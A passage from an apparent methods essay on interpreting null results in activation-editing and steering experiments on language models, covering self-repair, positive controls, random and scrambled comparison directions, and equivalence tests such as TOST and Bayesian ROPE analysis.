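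Holding components fixed at their outputs from the unedited run also helps distinguish compensation from a second copy. In the invented example, the heads that carry the number from "key" to "cabinets" write "singular" with or without the edit, so holding them fixed changes almost nothing and the null result remains. Compensating components change their outputs after the edit, so holding them fixed reveals the edit's effect.

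The drawback is that later components also transmit the edit's intended effects. Holding a component that would have passed "plural" on to the verb makes the effect smaller, and holding all later components leaves only the direct effect. The test therefore works best on a small, well-chosen group of components. Combining activations from two runs may also put the model in an unnatural state.

Cutting a single connection may not be enough to trigger compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs to selected backup heads, but this didn't produce the backup response that followed full ablation. The backup heads were apparently also responding to other changes in the network.

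For ablations, Rushing and Nanda recommend a much narrower intervention, freezing only the normalization scale. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) applies the same idea to gradient-based importance estimates, which otherwise include the rescaling and so understate a component's importance.

### Comparing direct with total effects

Finally, researchers can check whether an edit's direct effect is much larger than its total effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) gives a simple way to measure a component's direct effect. Just before the final normalization, researchers subtract the component's output from the residual stream and add its output from the other run, so the change affects no later component. To measure the total effect, they make the same replacement at the component's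 usual place and let the rest of the model respond.

If the direct effect on the logit difference is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.05, later components must have offset almost all of the direct effect. The calculation takes little compute, but it applies to few sites. Only the last token's residual stream feeds directly into the prediction, so an edit at "key" has a direct effect of zero by definition. Even at the last token, an early or middle layer may store the subject's number in a form that later layers must convert into a choice of verb. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones. A direct effect near zero is therefore not evidence against compensation.

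The difference between the two measures also includes later components' normal processing of the edited information, not just compensation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) adds that a total effect contains an interaction term as well as direct and indirect parts, because later nonlinear steps combine the edited component's output with information that bypasses it.

Even a clear gap between the measures can be hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By their definition this is self-repair of 0.7x, but the early component's net contribution to the logit was only 0.3x to begin with. The small total effect correctly measures how much the output depends on the component, but it would be wrong to infer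 that the component does little.

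## Positive controls and comparison edits

In the invented example, editing the subject's number at "cabinets" alone lowered the outcome by 0.05 logits, while editing it at both "key" and "cabinets" lowered it by 5.2. The larger effect revealed a second copy of the number and showed that the experiment could work. Before that, a bug could have explained the null result equally well. For example, the code might have passed the edited activation to the validation probe while the model kept using the original. The probes at later layers would then have read "singular" again, as they did.

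A positive control is an edit already known to change the outcome. If it has no effect either, the problem may be in the experiment rather than in the researchers' beliefs about the model. The control should therefore use the same site, prompts, outcome measure and code as the edit being tested, since any of these could hide an effect. The double edit only partly qualifies because it adds a second site, so it can't show that any edit at "cabinets" alone would have affected the verb.

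To find out, the researchers could calculate the gradient of the logit difference at "cabinets", which is the direction of change in that activation that raises the difference fastest. An edit in the opposite direction should favour "are" whether or not the activation stores grammatical number. If a 6-unit edit in that direction also did nothing, either the code is broken or this activation has little influence on the verb. In both cases, the original null result would not be evidence about number in particular.

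A control on a different outcome is less useful. The patch Reblitz-Richardson tested on Llama changed the model's moral judgments, but this couldn't make the null result on refusal any more informative, because refusal was near its ceiling.

### A ladder of edits

One strong positive control shows only that the experiment can detect a strong effect. Detecting a drop of 5.2 logits is no guarantee of detecting 0.4, the smallest effect of interest in the example. Reblitz-Richardson recommends a calibration ladder, which places the measurement between a floor and a matched random reference on one side and known positives on the other. For the invented experiment, with several strengths of positive control, it could look like this:

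| Rung | Edit at "cabinets" | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Replace the activation with itself | Whether the code changes the output by accident |
| Comparison edits | Move it 6 units in directions that carry no information about number | How much any edit of this size changes the verb |
| Edit under test | Move it 6 units from singular towards plural | How much changing the number here changes the verb |
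| Positive controls | Make edits known to lower the outcome by about 0.4, 1 and 3 logits | How small an effect the experiment can detect |

The simpler comparison edits are easy to build. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) took the difference between a model's activations when it was finding the number before a given number and when it was finding the number after it. Shan then added this difference while the model was finding the letter after a given letter, to see whether it would lean towards the letter before. Shan ran 37 other edits alongside each of these: four that should have changed nothing, 32 that used random directions of the same norm, and one that used the difference between the wrong pair of operations. None of the 37 was a positive control. The successful transfer didn't need one, but the failed transfers are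 harder to interpret without one.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a steering direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. To find out how strong a direction had to be for their test to detect it, they made artificial directions with known cosine similarity to the gradient of the behaviour score, by mixing that gradient with a random direction at right angles to it. To count as detected, a direction generally had to beat the 95th percentile of three families of comparison directions.

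The artificial directions raised the behaviour score by 1.70 at a cosine of 0.02, by 3.94 at 0.15, and by 4.27 at 0.20. The test detected only those at 0.20. The real steering direction raised the score by 4.23, so the test could miss a direction with 93 percent of the real one's effect. A researcher who tested a weaker direction would therefore learn very little from a negative result.

Luo and colleagues also showed that directions for making a model continue an English text in French passed a stricter version of their test in both models they tried. They present these results before the negative ones, although they ran the experiments later, because a reader can't interpret a failed test without knowing that something can pass it.

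### A positive control that scored no better than chance

A positive control can also show that a measurement doesn't work at a particular site. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a given direction lay inside a model's "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space spanned by directions taken from texts about moral questions. The score is the length of the part inside the subspace divided by the direction's full length. If the direction for refusing requests scored low, it would seem largely separate from the model's representation of morality.

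The positive controls were moral directions, each held out in turn. At the last token before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct begins its answer, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile (0.557) for random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations. Because directions known to be moral scored low at this token, a low score there couldn't show that a direction was absent from the moral subspace.

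The cause was how few independent ways the activations varied at that token. The *participation ratio* estimates this number from the variances λ along the activations' principal axes:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is D if the variance is spread equally over D axes, and close to 1 if one axis has nearly all of it. The ratio was 14.7 at this token, compared with 40 or more at tokens inside the request. In a space with D equal dimensions, a random direction has on average k/D of its squared length inside a k-dimensional subspace. A random direction's typical score here would therefore be √(3/14.7) = 0.45, about the same as the known moral directions scored.

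A low participation ratio doesn't always invalidate the measurement. The activations of GPT-OSS-20B were similarly confined to a few dimensions at the token where it decides whether to refuse, but its moral directions scored 0.53 against 0.48 for the random reference. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats a low ratio as a warning and judges the measurement by comparing known directions with random ones.

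This experiment measured geometry and didn't edit anything, but the same comparison works for edits. If an edit known to work changes the outcome no more than random edits do, the experiment can't show that another edit has no effect.

### Positive controls for feature ablations

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the interpretation of null results can depend on positive controls. It trained SAEs on two layers each of the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In each of the four configurations, it selected the 150 features most strongly associated with a particular next token and treated each feature's token as its concept. It then ablated each feature and counted it as supported if the ablation harmed the prediction of its concept significantly more than other predictions.

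Of the 600 features, 405 had enough examples and a suitable match. Ablation supported the link between the feature and its concept for 45 percent of these. As a control, the study also ablated other features that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with different concepts, and measured the effect on the original feature's concept. Only 0.5 percent of these controls passed, so knowing a feature's associated concept clearly helped predict the effect of ablating it.

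The other 55 percent are null results. Either those features have no specific effect on their concepts, or they have one that the test missed. To tell these apart, the study calculated the gradient of each concept token's logit and ablated that direction instead, which should harm the prediction of the concept.

| Configuration | Features supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
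|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90 percent of the positive controls across the two layers and supported 40 percent of the features. If real features were as easy to detect as the controls, about 44 percent (0.40/0.90) would have a specific effect. The true share could well be higher, because the gradient is chosen for its influence on the token and many features probably have weaker effects. Still, a test that never works can't explain most of the null results in this model.

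In Pythia-410M, many controls had the wrong sign, meaning that ablating the gradient direction harmed the concept less than it harmed other predictions. This may be a flaw in the controls. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction, which can be negative. For a small edit, the logit changes by about −h·g, where h is the activation and g is the gradient, so ablation raises the logit whenever h·g is negative. Adding a fixed amount in the direction opposite to g would be a better control, because the researchers would then choose the sign.

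In Pythia-410M, features at layer 8 passed the test at six times the rate of the controls, so the test can evidently detect some effects in that model. Those positive results still count as evidence, because almost none of the matched controls passed. The null results are inconclusive, because nobody knows how often the test misses a real effect in that model.

Even the 90 percent figure needs some caution, because the way the study selected configurations favours a high detection rate. It used the same score to judge whether the controls were valid and to count detections, and it kept only the configurations where few controls had the wrong sign.

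The study also tried the reverse edit, activating each feature where it was normally inactive. Of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test, 100 passed this one. The reverse edit had no matched controls, so some of the 100 may have passed only because it disturbed the model in a general way. But a researcher who had only ablated these features might have dismissed many that can affect their concepts.

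### Random directions are not harmless

Comparison edits show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. People mostly use them to challenge positive results, but they can also help explain null results. Suppose random 6-unit edits lower the outcome by 0.5 logits because they make the model less certain. An edit that leaves the outcome unchanged at +4.0 may then have a specific effect of +0.5, cancelled by the general damage.

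The simplest comparison edit moves the activation as far as the original edit did, but in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to the tested one. Luo and colleagues drew 320 random directions, and their cosines with the real steering direction had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Yet after matching for general disturbance, the random directions still raised the behaviour score by about a quarter as much as the real direction did.

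A single random direction is a poor comparison because another might behave quite differently. In one experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the only random direction lowered a measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at a fairly high strength. The real directions had much larger effects, and these went the intended way. If they had been weaker, the experiment would have needed more random directions to show whether a 6.6-point drop was typical.

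Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along random directions can change a model's replies more often than steering along the direction being tested. An earlier experiment had steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for harmfulness, and 23 percent of its replies had switched between complying and refusing. That experiment had no random comparison, so Reblitz-Richardson ran one on 100 requests, using 20 random directions and two very large edit sizes. This time the harmfulness direction switched no replies. For the random directions, the 95th percentile was 61 percent of replies at one size and 83 percent at the other.

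The random edits had pushed the model's preferences towards zero, the point where its reply would change, and many preferences were close enough to cross it. The harmfulness direction had moved every preference the same way, further from zero. Counting only switched replies would therefore have shown a strong effect for the random edits and none for the harmfulness direction, even though its effect was large and consistent.

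### Matching more than the norm

Two edits of equal norm can disturb a model by very different amounts, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small edit of size c along a unit vector v, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Matching c alone leaves vᵀFv free to vary. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every direction until the KL divergence on unrelated prompts was about 0.1. This makes the general disturbance equal, at least on those prompts, and any remaining difference has more to do with the behaviour under study.

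Researchers can also draw random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that the comparison edits mostly follow directions in which real activations vary. This fails when one dimension dominates the variance. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model that Reblitz-Richardson studied, a single dimension accounted for 59 percent of the variance, and nearly all the random directions lined up with it. The 95th percentile of their scores for overlap with the moral subspace was 0.92, so hardly any real direction could have stood out from them.

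Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first usually corrects this, but it can also obscure real structure. In one case, the refusal direction scored above its controls after this correction but below them when Reblitz-Richardson removed the dominant dimensions instead. When two reasonable corrections give conflicting results, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at another position or with another prompt format.

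A third kind of comparison edit uses a direction fitted to scrambled labels. In the example, researchers would shuffle the labels "singular" and "plural" among the training sentences and refit the edit direction by the same method. The new direction still reflects quirks of the sentences and the fitting method, but should no longer be connected with number. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, directions for seven behaviours in four models did substantially better than random, scrambled and KL-matched directions.

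### When the scrambled direction works too

Eftekharizadeh got a very different result from scrambled labels. The experiment tested whether a model's explanation depends on an expert's supposed opinion, using fitted directions that captured which answer the expert had named. Erasing such a direction should have shifted the explanation if the model was using that information. Of the three main models, Llama-3.2-3B showed the largest effect, but this was only 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the expert's answer in the text.

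Directions that Eftekharizadeh fitted after scrambling the answer labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the real direction's effect. The result therefore failed a rule set beforehand, which required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50 percent. Random directions with matching covariance had much smaller effects, with the opposite sign, so that comparison alone would have made the real direction look specific to the expert's answer.

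Eftekharizadeh then checked how large each edit had been. Every direction had a norm of 1, but an erasure is only as large as the component it removes from the activation. The scrambled edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real ones, so their size doesn't explain why they worked. The covariance-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large.

The same check weakened the one result that passed. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activation along the direction with its value from a run in which the expert had named another answer. The effect was small, but larger than that of either kind of comparison edit. However, the real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled edits and 12 times as large as the covariance-matched ones, which might explain its larger effect.

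Scrambled directions may still point partly along the real one, which weakens them as controls. To make theirs, Luo and colleagues took the difference between each positive and negative example, reversed the sign of a random selection of these differences, and averaged the results. A quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.8.

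Using more examples doesn't solve this. Every pair's difference contains some of the real direction. When the signs are random, these parts mostly cancel in the average, but so does everything else, and both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. After normalization, the scrambled direction contains about as much of the real direction as it would with fewer examples.

The problem could be worse for erasure, since erasing v and erasing −v are the same edit. A scrambled direction that points almost exactly opposite to the real one would reproduce the full effect. Some of Eftekharizadeh's 61 to 76 percent might therefore come from scrambled directions that still contained the real one, which would make a real effect look unspecific. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels differently, by relabelling the answers separately for each question, so the figures from Luo and colleagues don't carry over directly.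 The cosines between the real and scrambled directions would help show whether this happened, and calculating them takes almost no computing.

### Is "not established" too strict?

Eftekharizadeh treats positive and failed results differently in all these tests. A positive result counts as evidence that the model uses the information only if the edit has a larger effect than its comparison edits, and even that may not be enough. A failed test leaves use "not established" rather than disproved, because the model might use a different direction, a nonlinear encoding or other components.

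This was the right verdict for that study, which had no positive control for the tested edit. The closest equivalent came from development work with a differently worded hint, where 24 of 476 components recovered 91 percent of the hint's effect on the answer. This showed that the methods could find a large effect on an answer, but the later experiments involved a much smaller effect on an explanation. The deliberately large edit that changed the text isn't a positive control either, since Eftekharizadeh says it doesn't show that the actual edits were strong enough to change the text.

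Used as a general rule, though, it treats very different experiments alike. Suppose one team's positive controls all fail, while another team reliably detects a control effect of 0.4 logits at the same site and then finds no effect from an edit that passed its manipulation check. Both would have to report "not established". The second team has learned more, and with a suitable statistical test it could claim that this edit changes the outcome by less than 0.4 logits.

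That claim is about one edit at one site. In the invented example, it could be true of the edit at "cabinets" even though the double edit showed that the model's choice of verb depends heavily on the subject's number. Eftekharizadeh's caution is therefore justified for claims about whether a model uses a property anywhere, but too strict for claims about a particular, well-tested edit.

Passing a positive control doesn't remove the need for enough data. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of audio and emotion that included physiological measurements, ran positive controls on each participant separately, and they passed. Only a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect at the individual level. The controls must have been easier to detect than the effect of interest, so using controls with several effect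 sizes is more useful than using one.

In the same study, cleaning the recordings made a known effect easier to detect but didn't increase the effect of interest, which also strengthened the null result. Researchers who edit activations could do something similar by rerunning the positive control and the edit under test with a more sensitive outcome measure. If the positive control's effect becomes clearer while the edit under test still shows no effect, an insensitive measurement is a less likely explanation for the null result.

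## Testing that the effect is too small to matter

In the invented example, the full-size edit at "cabinets" lowered the outcome by an average of 0.05 logits over 400 prompts, with a standard error of 0.10 after allowing for shared templates. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising this result would be if the true effect were exactly zero. It would not be surprising at all (p = 0.62), because the estimate is only half a standard error from zero.

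This doesn't show that the edit had no effect. An estimate of −0.5 with a standard error of 1.0 would give the same p-value, and its 95 percent confidence interval would run from −2.5 to +1.5. The data would then be compatible both with no effect and with an edit that removed more than half of the model's margin of 4.0.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, still call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

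### Why good power doesn't solve the problem

A natural remedy is to accept a non-significant result as evidence of no meaningful effect if the experiment had enough power to detect one. Regulators once judged generic drugs this way. To show that a generic delivered the same amount of drug into the blood as the original, a company had to find no significant difference between them and have an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect a difference that mattered.

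Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that a more precise study can fail this rule when a less precise one passes. In one of his examples, differences of up to 20 units were acceptable and a study observed a difference of 10 between two drugs. Under the rule, the drugs counted as equivalent if the standard error was 6 but not if it was 2, because the smaller standard error made the difference statistically significant.

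The rule can also be too lenient. Suppose the edit had lowered the outcome by 0.19 logits and the smallest effect of interest were 0.3. The result would not be significant, and the minimum detectable effect of 0.28 would satisfy the power requirement, so the rule would pass it. Yet the 95 percent interval would extend to −0.39, so an effect that matters would still be plausible. Schuirmann calculated that with 40 degrees of freedom, close to the 39 here, the rule could pass drugs that differed by the full unacceptable amount up to 9.6 percent of the time.

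A power calculation is useful for planning an experiment, but once the results are in, the estimate and its standard error show more directly which effect sizes the data rule out.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, and requires the data to refute that. Let θ be the true average effect and Δ the smallest effect of interest. The researchers want to show that θ lies between −Δ and +Δ. It could fail to do so in two ways, which gives two null hypotheses:

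lower null hypothesis: θ ≤ −Δ

upper null hypothesis: θ ≥ +Δ

Each has its own test statistic, which measures how many standard errors separate the estimate from that bound:

t_lower = (estimate + Δ) / standard error

t_upper = (estimate − Δ) / standard error

The researchers reject the lower null hypothesis if t_lower is at least t\*, and the upper one if t_upper is at most −t\*. For one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, t\* is the 95th percentile of the t distribution. With 40 template averages, the distribution has 39 degrees of freedom and t\* is 1.685.

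They can claim equivalence only if they reject both, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values. This procedure is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. Schuirmann showed its advantages over the power rule for drug trials, and Lakens wrote a practical guide to it for psychologists.

TOST doesn't need the usual correction for running two tests. The true effect can't be both below −Δ and above +Δ, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

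TOST also has a simple equivalent in terms of confidence intervals. Rearranging the two conditions gives

estimate − t\* × standard error ≥ −Δ

estimate + t\* × standard error ≤ +Δ

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90 percent confidence interval, which leaves 5 percent in each tail. The test passes exactly when the whole interval lies inside the bounds. A 95 percent interval corresponds to one-sided tests at the 2.5 percent level.

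For the full-size edit, the 90 percent interval is −0.05 ± 1.685 × 0.10, or −0.22 to +0.12.

| Bounds | t_lower | t_upper | Larger p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.4 | 3.5 | −4.5 | 0.0006 | Equivalent to zero |
| ±0.2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.07 | Inconclusive |

The researchers had chosen 0.4 logits, 5 percent of the effect of swapping the noun, as their smallest effect of interest. They can conclude that this edit's average effect is smaller than 0.4 logits, but not that it is smaller than 0.2, because a drop of slightly more than 0.2 is still compatible with the data. Failing the test with the tighter bounds doesn't show that the effect exceeds 0.2 either.

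### Four possible results

Researchers can test for both a difference and equivalence, because these are separate questions. Lakens describes the four possible combinations of results. The invented results below use equivalence bounds of ±0.4 and 39 degrees of freedom.

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent to zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
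| −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.22 to 0.12 | No | Yes | Any average effect is too small to matter |
| −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.39 to −0.05 | Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.52 to −0.18 | Yes | No | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.47 to 0.37 | No | No | Inconclusive |

The first and last rows have the same estimate, and neither is significant, but only the first is evidence that the effect is negligible.

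With a standard error of 0.10 and equivalence bounds of ±0.4, an inconclusive result is impossible. Any estimate within 0.202 of zero is non-significant, and any estimate within 0.231 of zero passes the equivalence test, so every non-significant result also passes. In general, for bounds of ±Δ, researchers can rule out an inconclusive result by keeping the standard error below about Δ/3.7. This target is demanding but useful when they expect a null.

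Large experiments often detect effects that are real but negligible. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, studied language models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. They compared five ways of choosing the subnetworks and found that all ten pairs of designs were equivalent to within ±0.03 in the model's loss. Six pairs were also detectably different. Someone who looked only for significant differences would have reported that the choice usually matters.

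### Power for an equivalence test

An equivalence test needs its own power calculation, because the researchers now hope to find an estimate close to zero. Both tests pass only if the estimate lies within Δ − t\* × standard error of zero. If the true effect is zero, and the normal distribution is a good enough approximation, the probability of this is

power ≈ 2Φ(Δ / standard error − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

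For bounds of ±0.4, the power is 2Φ(2.355) − 1, or about 98 percent. For bounds of ±0.2, it is only about 28 percent, because the estimate would have to fall within 0.036 logits of zero. This approximation slightly overstates the power. Schuirmann's exact calculation for nearly the same case, with bounds of two standard errors and 40 degrees of freedom, gives just under 25 percent. The inconclusive result for ±0.2 was therefore the most likely outcome even if the edit did nothing.

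To reach 80 percent power, Δ has to be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. (The second number is 1.28 instead of the usual 0.84 because the estimate can miss on either side, so each side gets half of the permitted 20 percent.) If s is the standard deviation of the template averages, the number of templates needed is

n = 2.93² × s² / Δ²

Here s = 0.10 × √40 = 0.63, so bounds of 0.2 would require about 86 templates, just over twice as many as the researchers have.

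With the 40 templates, the tightest bounds that give the equivalence test 80 percent power are ±0.29. This is very close to the minimum detectable effect of 0.28, so an experiment designed to detect an effect of a given size is usually almost large enough to rule out an effect of that size.

These figures assume a true effect of exactly zero, but it is safer to plan for a small one. If the edit lowers the outcome by 0.2 logits, half the smallest effect of interest, the power with bounds of 0.4 falls from 98 to 64 percent.

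### Where the bounds come from

An equivalence test will pass with any data if the bounds are wide enough, so the result means little without a reason for the bounds. Tomek and colleagues give an example where the hypothesis provides that reason. Suppose a drug halves a muscle's force, and researchers suspect it does this by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that this much weakness would require a change of about 0.3 pH units. The researchers could set bounds of ±0.1, and if the measured change fell inside them, acidity alone could not explain the weakness. Setting the bound for an edit as a share of the natural effect follows the same reasoning.

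Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing the bounds set them at the smallest effect they have the resources to study. This at least stops them from choosing the bounds after seeing the results. But a team with fewer prompts gets wider bounds. With ten templates, the invented experiment would have bounds of about ±0.58, and passing the test would be weaker evidence that the effect is too small to matter.

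Researchers can also base the margin on how much the measurement varies. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared linear and nonlinear probes that predicted when a model was making an error. Across ten models, the two kinds of probe were equivalent within ±0.03 on a correlation measure. This margin was twice the largest difference that typically arose from picking one good layer over another. It is therefore a reasonable standard for calling a difference no bigger than those caused by other arbitrary choices, but it doesn't show that a difference of 0.03 is unimportant.

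*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with choosing bounds after seeing the results. Bonás and colleagues edited activations to change how often models proposed harmful actions. They compared a direction built from the original model's behaviour with one built from a compressed copy's behaviour, to see whether the two worked equally well. A reviewer suggested bounds of ±7 percentage points after the results were known. All five comparisons passed, but Bonás and colleagues labelled the analysis exploratory because nobody had established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

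The 7-point margin was clearly too wide for one of the models, Ministral-3-8B. The original direction raised that model's rate of harmful actions by only 6.3 points, so even a substitute that did nothing would have fallen within the margin. The interval for the difference between the two directions was much more informative, running from −3.4 to +0.3 points. A 7-point margin is much easier to defend for Qwen3.5-9B, where both directions raised the rate by more than 76 points.

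A bound chosen after seeing the results can be more credible if it comes from an outside source. *Vocabulary Learning During Reading*, a psychology study, also added its equivalence test after obtaining the results. It took the bound from a published meta-analysis, using the lower end of the confidence interval for the average effect in that field. The researchers could still have chosen a convenient meta-analysis, but they had less freedom than if they had picked a number themselves. They also reported the smallest effect that their data could reject.

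### Reporting the tightest bound

Researchers can avoid choosing a bound by reporting the smallest one that would have passed:

tightest bound = |estimate| + t\* × standard error

For the full-size edit, the 95 percent upper limit on the size of the average effect is 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22 logits. Readers who care only about effects above 0.4 can accept the null result, but the experiment doesn't settle whether there is an effect of 0.1. The limit is valid even though the researchers calculated it from the data. It becomes misleading only if they round it up to 0.25 and present that as the smallest effect they had cared about from the start.

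*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this approach to test whether language models can detect edits to their activations. The score was the probability that a model reported a change more strongly on an edited run than on an unedited one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was 0.5007, and the tightest bound was 0.0015 on either side of 0.5.

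That bound is very tight partly because one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its score had to be exactly 0.5. Its confidence in that answer did differ between edited and unedited runs, with a score of 0.647. The null result therefore holds for the model's stated answer, as Ferrara says, but not for everything the model outputs.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied why a new version of an AI model scores research proposals differently from the old one. They fixed their analysis before collecting each stage of their data, and they report an exclusion bound and a minimum detectable effect for their null results. Giving both versions the same background facts changed the gap between them by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.039 to 0.158. Their equivalence test ruled out changes of 0.143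 or more. The gaps were about 0.3 standard deviations on the study's main reference set, so missing facts could still explain nearly half of the difference, but not all of it.

### Opposite effects that cancel

TOST as described so far tests the average effect, which can be near zero when large effects in opposite directions cancel out. Zhang and Yang found that one new model was on average 0.11 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor across a large set of proposals, with an interval that included zero. But the direction of the difference changed with the quality of the proposals, so the average was a poor summary of how the new model behaved.

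The invented example has the same problem, since the edit's average effect is negligible but its effect on a typical prompt isn't. In the pilot, the changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 logits across prompts. Apart from rounding, each change is exactly the edit's effect on that prompt, so this spread isn't measurement noise. If the changes are roughly normally distributed around −0.05, the edit lowered the outcome by more than 0.4 logits on about 39 percent of prompts and raised it by more than 0.4 on about 35 percent.

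Some of this variation may be general disturbance that any edit of the same size would cause. To check, the researchers can calculate the average absolute change in each template for both the edit to grammatical number and the comparison edits, then compare the two across the 40 templates with a paired test. If the number edit moves the outcome no further than the comparison edits do, there is little reason to think the variation is related to number. If it moves the outcome much further, the edit probably has specific effects that cancel out.

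Predicting where the sign should change is more informative. For example, suppose the edit lowers the outcome by an average of 0.5 when the distractor is plural and raises it by an average of 0.4 when the distractor is singular, and half of the templates have each kind. The overall average is still −0.05, with a standard error of 0.10, so the edit passes TOST with bounds of ±0.4 even though the average effect in each group is at least that large.

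A test of the difference between the groups reveals the problem. With an overall standard deviation of 0.63 between template averages, the standard deviation within each group would be about 0.44. The difference of 0.9 then has a standard error of

0.44 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.14

which gives a t statistic of about 6.4. A non-significant difference between the groups would not show that the effects were the same, for the reasons that began this section. To claim that the edit has a negligible average effect on both kinds of sentence, the researchers need a separate equivalence test for each. If the two groups don't really differ, each test has about 76 percent power with bounds of 0.4, because it uses only 20 templates.

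The researchers should choose the groups before they see the effects, and test any pattern they notice afterwards on new templates.

### Bayesian alternatives

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. One hypothesis is usually that the effect is exactly zero. The other is that there is an effect, and it needs a *prior distribution* to describe what sizes of effect to expect.

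The Bayes factor can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the alternative hypothesis for the full-size edit is a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the Bayes factor is 3.7 in favour of no effect, which most people would consider modest evidence. With a standard deviation of 4 logits, it rises to 35, because the wider prior puts more probability on large effects and so predicts the same data less well.

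This dependence is useful when a theory predicts the size of an effect. If researchers claim that a site carries most of the information about grammatical number, they should expect a drop of several logits, and a Bayes factor can show how badly that prediction failed. A significance test can't provide evidence in favour of zero.

However, an effect of exactly zero is an odd hypothesis for most edits, since even an irrelevant edit usually changes the output a little. Suppose a huge experiment estimated the effect as −0.05 with a standard error of 0.01. Using the prior with a standard deviation of 0.4, the Bayes factor would be more than 6,000 to 1 against zero, even though the effect would be far too small to matter to the researchers.

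The other Bayesian method still uses the range of negligible effects, but calls it the *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE. Researchers combine the prior with the data to get a *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible effect, and then calculate the probability that the effect lies inside the region. With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the probability that the edit's average effect lies within ±0.4 is above 99.9 percent, and within ±0.2 it is about 92 percent. A common rule is to accept equivalence only if the central 95 percent of the posterior lies inside the region, which is slightly stricter than TOST.

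The ROPE method directly gives the probability that an effect is negligible, which is often what people want to know. It also extends naturally to models that estimate a separate effect for each template, which helps when effects in different templates cancel out. But the probability depends on the prior, and the method doesn't guarantee that false claims of equivalence will stay below 5 percent. Researchers also still have to justify the bounds.

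For a single edit with 40 templates and no strong prior information, TOST and a ROPE analysis will usually agree, and TOST is easier for a reviewer to check. Lakens also argues for TOST, noting that researchers can use it without changing their statistical philosophy. A ROPE analysis is more attractive when earlier experiments on similar models provide a well-founded prior, or when the researcher also wants to study variation between prompts.

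### A precise null from a failed edit

None of these methods can show that an edit changed the representation. They use only the outcome, so they measure the effect of whatever the researchers actually did to the activation.

The first, undersized edit in the example had a completeness of only 0.35, yet it can pass the same test as the full-size edit. It changed the outcome by −0.03 logits. If its standard error was also 0.10, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.20 to +0.14, which is within the bounds of ±0.4.

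The extreme case is an edit of strength zero. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength of each edit by a rule, and for reducing harmful actions in Qwen3.5-9B the rule gave zero. The "edited" responses were the unedited ones, so the estimated effect was exactly 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. This result would pass an equivalence test with any bounds, and they rightly left it out of their equivalence analysis.

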